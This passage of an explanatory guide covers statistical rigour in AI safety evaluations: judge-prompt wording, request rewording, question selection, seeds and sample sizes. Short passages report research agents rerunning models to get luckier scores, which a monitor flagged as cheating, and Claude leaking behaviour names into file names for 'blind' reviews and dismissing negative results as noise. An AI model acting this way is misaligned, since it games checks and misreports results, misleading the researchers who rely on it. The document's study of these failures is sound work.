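| Claim by claim | None | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Whole answer | Expert | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Whole answer | None | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The judge labeled 13.3% or 37.5% of the same 400 answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Zhang did not repeat identical prompts to measure the judge's own noise, but noise can't explain a gap this large. If 7% of the 400 verdicts flipped at random between two runs, the harmful rate would typically move by only about 1.3 points, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel.

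The third wording gave the highest rate in all four rows, and also did so for four of the other five models. Zhang suggests that its expert persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, since the third wording also gave the highest rate in the rows without a persona.

Zhang summarises the results as swings, meaning the highest rate minus the lowest. Over all 12 prompts, the swing averaged 13.4 points across the six models. For rewording alone, Zhang took each model's largest swing within any one combination of method and persona, and the average was 10.8 points. Swings tend to grow with the number of prompts, because an extra prompt can set a new high or low but can't bring the two closer together. If the results follow a bell curve, the expected swing is 1.7 standard deviations for 3 prompts, 3.3 for 12 and 5.0 for 100, although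 the underlying spread is the same each time. The two averages therefore don't show that rewording causes about 80% of the variation and that method and persona cause the rest.

A standard deviation does not grow with the number of prompts in this way, so it is better for comparing studies. Calculated from the table above, DeepSeek V3's standard deviation is 8.8 points over all 12 prompts and 9.1 points among wordings with the same method and persona. Fixing the method and persona did not narrow the spread for this model, even though the swing fell from 24.2 to 20.1 points.

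Most of the sensitivity came from the 100 requests about copyright, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, and the wording seems to sway the judge's verdict. A team whose questions produce clearly harmful or clearly harmless answers can expect a smaller effect than Zhang's headline figures.

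Messing had three judges score 141 answers from a safety test on which 94% of answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that made one judge stricter and another more lenient. In a single-judge study like Zhang's, this would appear as an effect of wording. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, a newer and larger judge, changed no more verdicts after a rewording than after an identical repeat. They also found that the most stable of their four small judges under one safety policy was the least stable under another, so a judge's results on somebody else's test are a poor guide to how it will do on a new one.

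The effect of rewording also depends on the kind of verdict the judge gives. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, compared the verdicts of 25 judges under two wordings of each instruction and subtracted the disagreement that appeared when they repeated one wording unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points when judges picked the more relevant of two passages, 5.7 when they decided whether a statement was true, and 18.1 when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The finer scale is only part of the reason, because coherence remained the least stable task after the team collapsed the ratings into two categories. Coherence is also vaguer than factual truth, and "harmful" may be just as vague if the judge gets no definition.

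None of this shows which wording is right. Zhang had no human labels, and the mean of 12 prompts is no closer to the truth than a single prompt if most of the 12 are too strict. To find the right wording, a team has to label some answers by hand. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, compared its judge with human labels on 320 answers, and the labellers did not know which condition each answer came from. The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the answers marked as misaligned and 99% of the others.

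### Rewording the request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, kept the judge's prompt fixed and varied the wording of the harmful requests. They tested five models on 370 requests, each in its standard wording and four others. The paper calls these requests "seeds", but they are unrelated to random seeds. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the others.

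Some of those flips could be luck, since each additional wording gives a model another chance to answer unsafely. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times at temperature 0 and counted the requests whose answers became unsafe in any repeat. They found none among the 370 requests for either of the two models they tested this way, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in their text. For these two models, the flips therefore come from the wording. They did not run this check on the other three models, and sampling noise would add flips at higher temperatures.

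Average rates changed less than individual answers did. The mean share of unsafe answers across the five models stayed between 8% and 13% in every wording. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons between a new wording and the standard one. Six were significant after correction for multiple tests, and in five of those the new wording made the model safer. Rewording also affected harmless requests. The models answered 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests in the standard wording but refused them in at least one other. Rewording seems to change the answers to individual requests in both directions, and much of this change cancels out in the average.

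The figure a team needs depends on its claim. To find out whether users could get an unsafe answer by accident, the team should count the requests that fail in at least one wording and report how many wordings it tried, because the count rises as wordings are added. In this study, one wording revealed on average 53% of the failures found by all five together, and three wordings revealed 85%. To compare two models' usual behaviour, the team should use the mean over wordings.

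In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) doubt that models are as sensitive to wording as earlier research suggested. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional scoring matched the answer's text against a fixed form or compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. The other method used a judge model to decide whether the answer agreed with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates with the traditional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from correct answers in an unexpected form. A judge model isn't the only remedy, since the traditional scoring on MATH recognised equivalent expressions and was about as stable as the judge.

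This looks like the opposite of Zhang's result, but Hua and colleagues' judge only had to check responses against a known correct answer, whereas Zhang's had to decide at what point a response became harmful. A judge avoids the errors of rigid matching but is itself sensitive to wording. Using one is worthwhile when there is an answer key but doubtful when the answers are borderline, and most safety tests have no answer key. Hua and colleagues varied the models' prompts and the choice of judge, but did not study how rewording the judge's instructions would affect the scores.

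In their human check, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions checked, while its overall accuracy barely changed. This also fits what Zhou and colleagues saw.

### Choosing the questions

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, asked their models two sets of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the model trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team picked afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Baek, Li and colleagues, who reused the original test files in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), describe the 48 as covering creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice.

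Both figures can be correct. The 20% was measured on eight prompts that bring the behaviour out well, while the 6% is a better estimate of how often the model would show it on a new question of the same general kind. Rewording the eight questions and averaging the results would not have closed the gap, because every version would still have been about the same eight subjects.

Nobody could have spotted this from the error bar either. The standard error accounts for the variation from drawing questions at random, but not for choosing questions based on the results. A team can still show striking examples, as long as it calculates its percentage from the questions it chose beforehand.

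### Reporting several wordings

The team should also write prompt variants before it sees any results, because picking among them afterwards exaggerates an effect just as picking the best training run does. It also helps to have someone check that the variants mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its wordings had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look unstable.

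Researchers need to use the same set of wordings for every condition they compare. Under each of Zhang's 12 judge prompts, DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a team that judged DeepSeek with the second wording in the table's first row (13.3%) and Sonnet with the third (18.7%) would have reported a higher rate for Sonnet.

Suppose the medical-advice team writes five wordings of its prompt and puts all 200 questions to both models in each. The invented results, in percent harmful, are:

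| | Bad advice | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Wording 2 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Wording 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Wording 4 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wording 5 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean | 12.4 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Each model now has 1,000 scores, but they are not 1,000 independent results, because a wording that invites harmful answers raises 200 of them at once. Each wording is a cluster. In simplified form, the variance of the mean that Messing derives is

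$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N V}$$

for *N* questions and *V* wordings. The last term contains sampling noise and the reactions of particular questions to particular wordings. More questions shrink the first and last terms and leave the middle one untouched.

The simplest way to account for the clusters is to analyze the five gaps. Their standard error is 1.3/√5 = 0.6 points, and with the t multiplier for five results, 2.8, the interval is 4.8 ± 1.6. Pairing helps here as it does with questions, since wordings that raise one model's rate tend to raise the other's. The standard correction for clusters can underestimate the standard error here, as it can with questions from only a few sources. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025),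 this tends to happen with fewer than roughly 20 clusters.

That interval covers new wordings of the same 200 questions. To cover new questions as well, the team averages each question's gap over the five wordings and computes the standard error of those 200 averages. If this were 1.8 points, the combined standard error would be √(0.6² + 1.8²) = 1.9, and the interval roughly 1.1 to 8.5. This is slightly too wide because both parts contain some of the same sampling noise. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* computes this kind of interval by resampling, redrawing questions and sampled answers together, and the prompt templates too where the study used several.

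The write-up should give the mean gap, the standard deviation between wordings and the result for each wording, as the table does. It should also include the full text of the prompts and the judge's instructions. Readers can then see whether one wording produced the whole effect. If the gap had been 15 points with one wording and about zero with the other four, the mean would still be close to 3 points, but the finding would apply only to that one wording.

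## How much repetition a short project needs before it makes a claim

Many people do their first AI safety experiments in programmes that last only a few months. One of these, MATS, pairs new researchers with mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a 12-week programme with $12,000 of computing per fellow, and fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 get $24,000 each. These budgets can be tight for reinforcement learning. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), a fellow's account of the cohort before the summer one, reports that a few fellows who used it spent $40,000 or more in three months.

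Mentors have published a good deal of advice for short projects, but it doesn't specify how many random seeds to use. Some of it prioritizes speed, while some emphasizes strong evidence.

### Speed first

In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez distinguish "de-risk mode" from "extended project mode". In de-risk mode, a researcher finds out as quickly as possible whether an idea works, usually with throwaway code. Once the idea looks sound, the researcher moves to extended project mode and adds code review, tests and shared infrastructure. Perez, who works at Anthropic and mentors MATS fellows, spends about 75% of his time in de-risk mode. He gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when he describes a strong collaborator.

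He advises the people he supervises to keep frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so they can start one in the evening and plan the next in the morning. If a run is too slow because of the test set, he suggests cutting the set to 1,000 questions or even 300, but probably no further.

At a harmful rate of 50%, where the noise is largest, 300 questions give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points, and 1,000 questions give plus or minus 3.1. Differences between two conditions are harder to detect. Without pairing, 300 questions per condition give 80% power only for a difference of about 11 points, and 1,000 for about 6. These samples are large enough to detect a large effect but too small to rank two similar countermeasures. The questions also have to be drawn at random. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post warns that some popular datasets are not shuffled, so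 the first 300 entries may differ from the rest.

Repetition doesn't have to slow a project down, though it still costs money. Training runs with different seeds don't depend on each other, so a team that can rent enough machines can do them all at once. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes a switch from running 2 GPUs for 8 hours overnight to running 32 GPUs for 30 minutes, which uses the same 16 GPU-hours.

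### What the claim requires

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, advises authors in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) to ask how confident they would be that similar experiments would give consistent results. How much evidence they need depends on what they claim.

An existence claim is a claim that something happened at least once, and Nanda accepts one example as support if the result is trustworthy. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice tells a user how to hurt a relative, for example, the team can quote the answer and needs no further runs to claim that the model gave it.

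Few teams want to claim only that, though. In the invented medical-advice experiment, the control also gave harmful answers to 7% of the questions, so one harmful answer doesn't show that the bad advice caused it. A team needs many questions but only one training run per model to claim that this particular model is more harmful than this particular control, so a team that has used a single seed can publish that claim. The general claim that bad medical advice makes models harmful requires several training runs per condition, several prompt wordings, and preferably more than one base model.

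Nanda also distrusts any exploratory result unless its p-value is below 0.001, because a researcher who is exploring could have tested a vast number of hypotheses. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time and those between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated 28% of the time. The stricter threshold is practical when data is easy to collect, because it requires a little over twice as many independent results as the usual 0.05 threshold for the same power.

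The data points need to be independent. If the medical-advice team entered ten identical answers to each question as separate results, the p-value of its paired comparison would fall from about 0.02 to below one in a billion. A tiny p-value from a small experiment is therefore a reason to check whether the data points share a question, prompt or training run.

The 0.001 significance threshold is very hard to meet with few training runs. With three runs per condition, a t-test meets it only if the two means differ by about seven between-run standard deviations. Researchers who want to generalise over seeds in a short project need another way to guard against chance results.

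### Exploring and confirming

The two kinds of advice are compatible if they apply to different stages of a project. Early on, a single run with one prompt is a reasonable way to decide which idea deserves another week, because a false lead wastes only a few days. Nanda recommends that a paper make only one to three claims, so most of what a team tries will never need repeating, and the team can repeat just the few results that support those claims.

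The confirming run needs fresh seeds and newly written prompts because the exploratory result was selected because it looked good. If a team tries 20 variants of a training recipe and none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05. If the team repeats the winner on new seeds, it has only a 2.5% chance of reaching significance again in the same direction. Any one ineffective variant therefore has about a 1 in 800 chance of passing both stages, which is nearly as strict as the 0.001 threshold.

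The effect will often be smaller when the team repeats the experiment. The team should then report the second figure as its estimate, because an average of the two would still include some of the luck in the first result. The team should also state which analyses it planned before it saw the data, as Nanda advises.

Automated researchers make this problem larger. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that proposed 1,601 training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper compares the agents' best method with ideas from human experts, and calls the agents' score "biased upwards" because it is the highest of roughly 150.

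A rough calculation shows how large such a bias can get. If 150 equally good methods, each with a true rate of 50%, were each tested on 200 questions and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 9 points above the true rate on average. The bias in the study is probably smaller, because each score combines three to five benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions:

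- The agents never saw one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods, which means that its scores are selected too.
- The final test was therefore Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another in conversation. Nobody used its results to choose a method.
- Each agent wrote up its method before training, and the system froze the text before any result came in, so that the agent couldn't adjust its reasons afterwards.

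A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model to try for a luckier score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of repetition also varied within their own study. They tested each human idea with three seeds, but the experiments that removed one part of the agents' set-up at a time were single runs, and they treat those results only as suggestive.

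### How many questions

Before a confirming run, a team can calculate how many questions it needs. For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Here δ is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference the team wants to be able to find. The term $\omega^2$ describes how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances from sampling answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. A team can estimate the variances from earlier data. The questions have to be independent.

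Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions if there is no sampling noise and $\omega^2$ = 1/9. (Miller derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would require 727 questions. A correlation of one third gives 1/9.) Most safety tests have sampling noise. If each model gives one sampled answer per question and the noise variance is 1/6, as in Miller's other examples, the number rises to about 3,900.

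Often the number of questions is fixed, and the team can only calculate the smallest effect it could detect. For 198 questions, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. No amount of further sampling would lower it below 6.6. Collecting the same 1,980 answers per model from 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2, so adding questions helps more than resampling whenever a team can write good ones.

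### Dividing a fixed budget

Miller's formula compares two finished models under one prompt. A general claim also has to allow for the seed and the wording. If the sources of variation act separately, the variance of a mean harmful rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{R}$$

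for *S* training seeds, *V* prompt wordings, *N* questions and *R* responses in total. This ignores interactions, such as a wording that affects only some questions.

In a hypothetical project, the standard deviations are 4 points between seeds, 5 between prompts, 30 between questions and 35 from sampling. The last two are consistent with a harmful rate of about 30%. The team can collect 3,000 responses per condition. With one seed, one prompt and 300 questions answered ten times each, the variance is 16 + 25 + 3 + 0.4 = 44.4, and the standard error is 6.7 points. With three seeds, five prompts and 200 questions, each answered once per combination of seed and prompt, the variance is 5.3 + 5 + 4.5 + 0.4 = 15.2, and the standard error is 3.9 points.

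An error bar computed from the first design's 300 question averages would be only 1.8 points and would not include variation from the seed or the prompt.

Pairing two conditions on the same prompts and questions removes any effect these have on both rates equally. Each condition still has its own training runs, so the seed variance counts twice, and so does the sampling variance. The last column of the table assumes the best case, in which the prompt and question effects cancel completely.

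| Seeds | Prompts | Questions | Answers per combination | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 10 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 200 | 5 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

A team estimating how harmful one kind of model is can most easily improve its estimate by writing four more prompts, which requires no training. To show that one kind of training does more harm than another, the team needs more seeds, because prompt effects shared by both conditions cancel out of the comparison. Extra prompts still help to the extent that they affect the two conditions differently, and in real projects the cancellation is only partial.

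Using three seeds instead of one adds two training runs per condition, or four for a comparison of two conditions. This hardly matters for a small model that trains in half an hour. If each run takes a weekend on a rented cluster, the extra runs may cost more than the rest of the project, and the team may do better to limit its claim to the two particular models it trained.

Even with three seeds per condition, a team can detect only large effects. A standard error of 3.4 points gives a minimum detectable effect of 9.5 points if the team knows the spread between runs in advance. If it has to estimate the spread from the same six runs, the minimum rises to about 12 points, which fits the rule that three runs per condition are enough for effects of about three standard deviations. The team can at least show readers how uncertain its result is by reporting an interval, as Agarwal and colleagues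 recommend.

The number of responses is the easiest thing to cut. If each of the 200 questions appears in only one of the five wordings, the team needs 600 responses for the three seeds instead of 3,000, and the standard error of one rate rises only from 3.9 to 4.1. The team can also add some variation without extra computing, for instance by giving each training run a new sample of the training data along with its new seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) supports this approach. It found that varying more sources of variation at once, even with a biased method, came closer to the ideal estimate while using 51 times less computing than the ideal procedure.

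### Do statistical rules help?

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that this kind of statistics has much to offer machine learning. In July 2025 he criticized the checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to submit with every paper. By then the checklist included detailed instructions on error bars. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, argues that the field progressed without significance tests and error bars, and that requiring them would slow it down. He thinks systematic error is usually a larger problem than sampling error. He would support a rule that authors release their code, data and models, so that readers can try a method and decide for themselves.

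Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, had asked why some researchers dismiss such reporting. In the discussion under her post, she points out that papers compare a new method with others in a few settings and then imply that it is better in general. She asks what the remedy is, if not better reporting of uncertainty. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Recht about the checklist, which he calls a nightmare of red tape. But he writes in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025) that a bad checklist doesn't make statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules". For example, he finds it useful to register a study's plan in advance, but would not want anyone to make that compulsory.

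Recht makes a strong case against compulsory formulas but a weaker one against repetition. He doesn't object to the checklist's original 2021 question about error bars over runs with different seeds, and he agrees that it is good to know whether a result is stable. Openness also works best when others have a reason to rerun the code. People who adopt a new training method soon notice if it doesn't work, but a claim that a countermeasure makes a model safe may not get that kind of test until something goes wrong. If the model is proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the training at all. Teams should still release the code and every question-level score, so that sceptical readers can add the seeds that the team lacked the resources to run.

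Repetition does nothing about systematic error. If a script applies the wrong chat format, or the judge mistakes refusals for harmful answers, then three seeds and five prompts will reproduce the mistake with a narrow error bar. AI coding assistants can add such errors. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* reports that when Claude was asked, in early 2026, to have other agents review datasets "blindly" and guess which behaviour each dataset showed, it frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name. Claude also tended to dismiss negative results as noise.

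Checks for such errors should therefore come before the extra seeds. Hughes and Perez warn that one bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of experiments, and every additional run adds to the work that must be repeated. Reading a few dozen raw answers from each condition takes an hour or so and catches many of the worst mistakes. For the most important results, Nanda tries to rewrite the experiment from scratch or get the same evidence another way. This can expose an error that every rerun of the original code would repeat.
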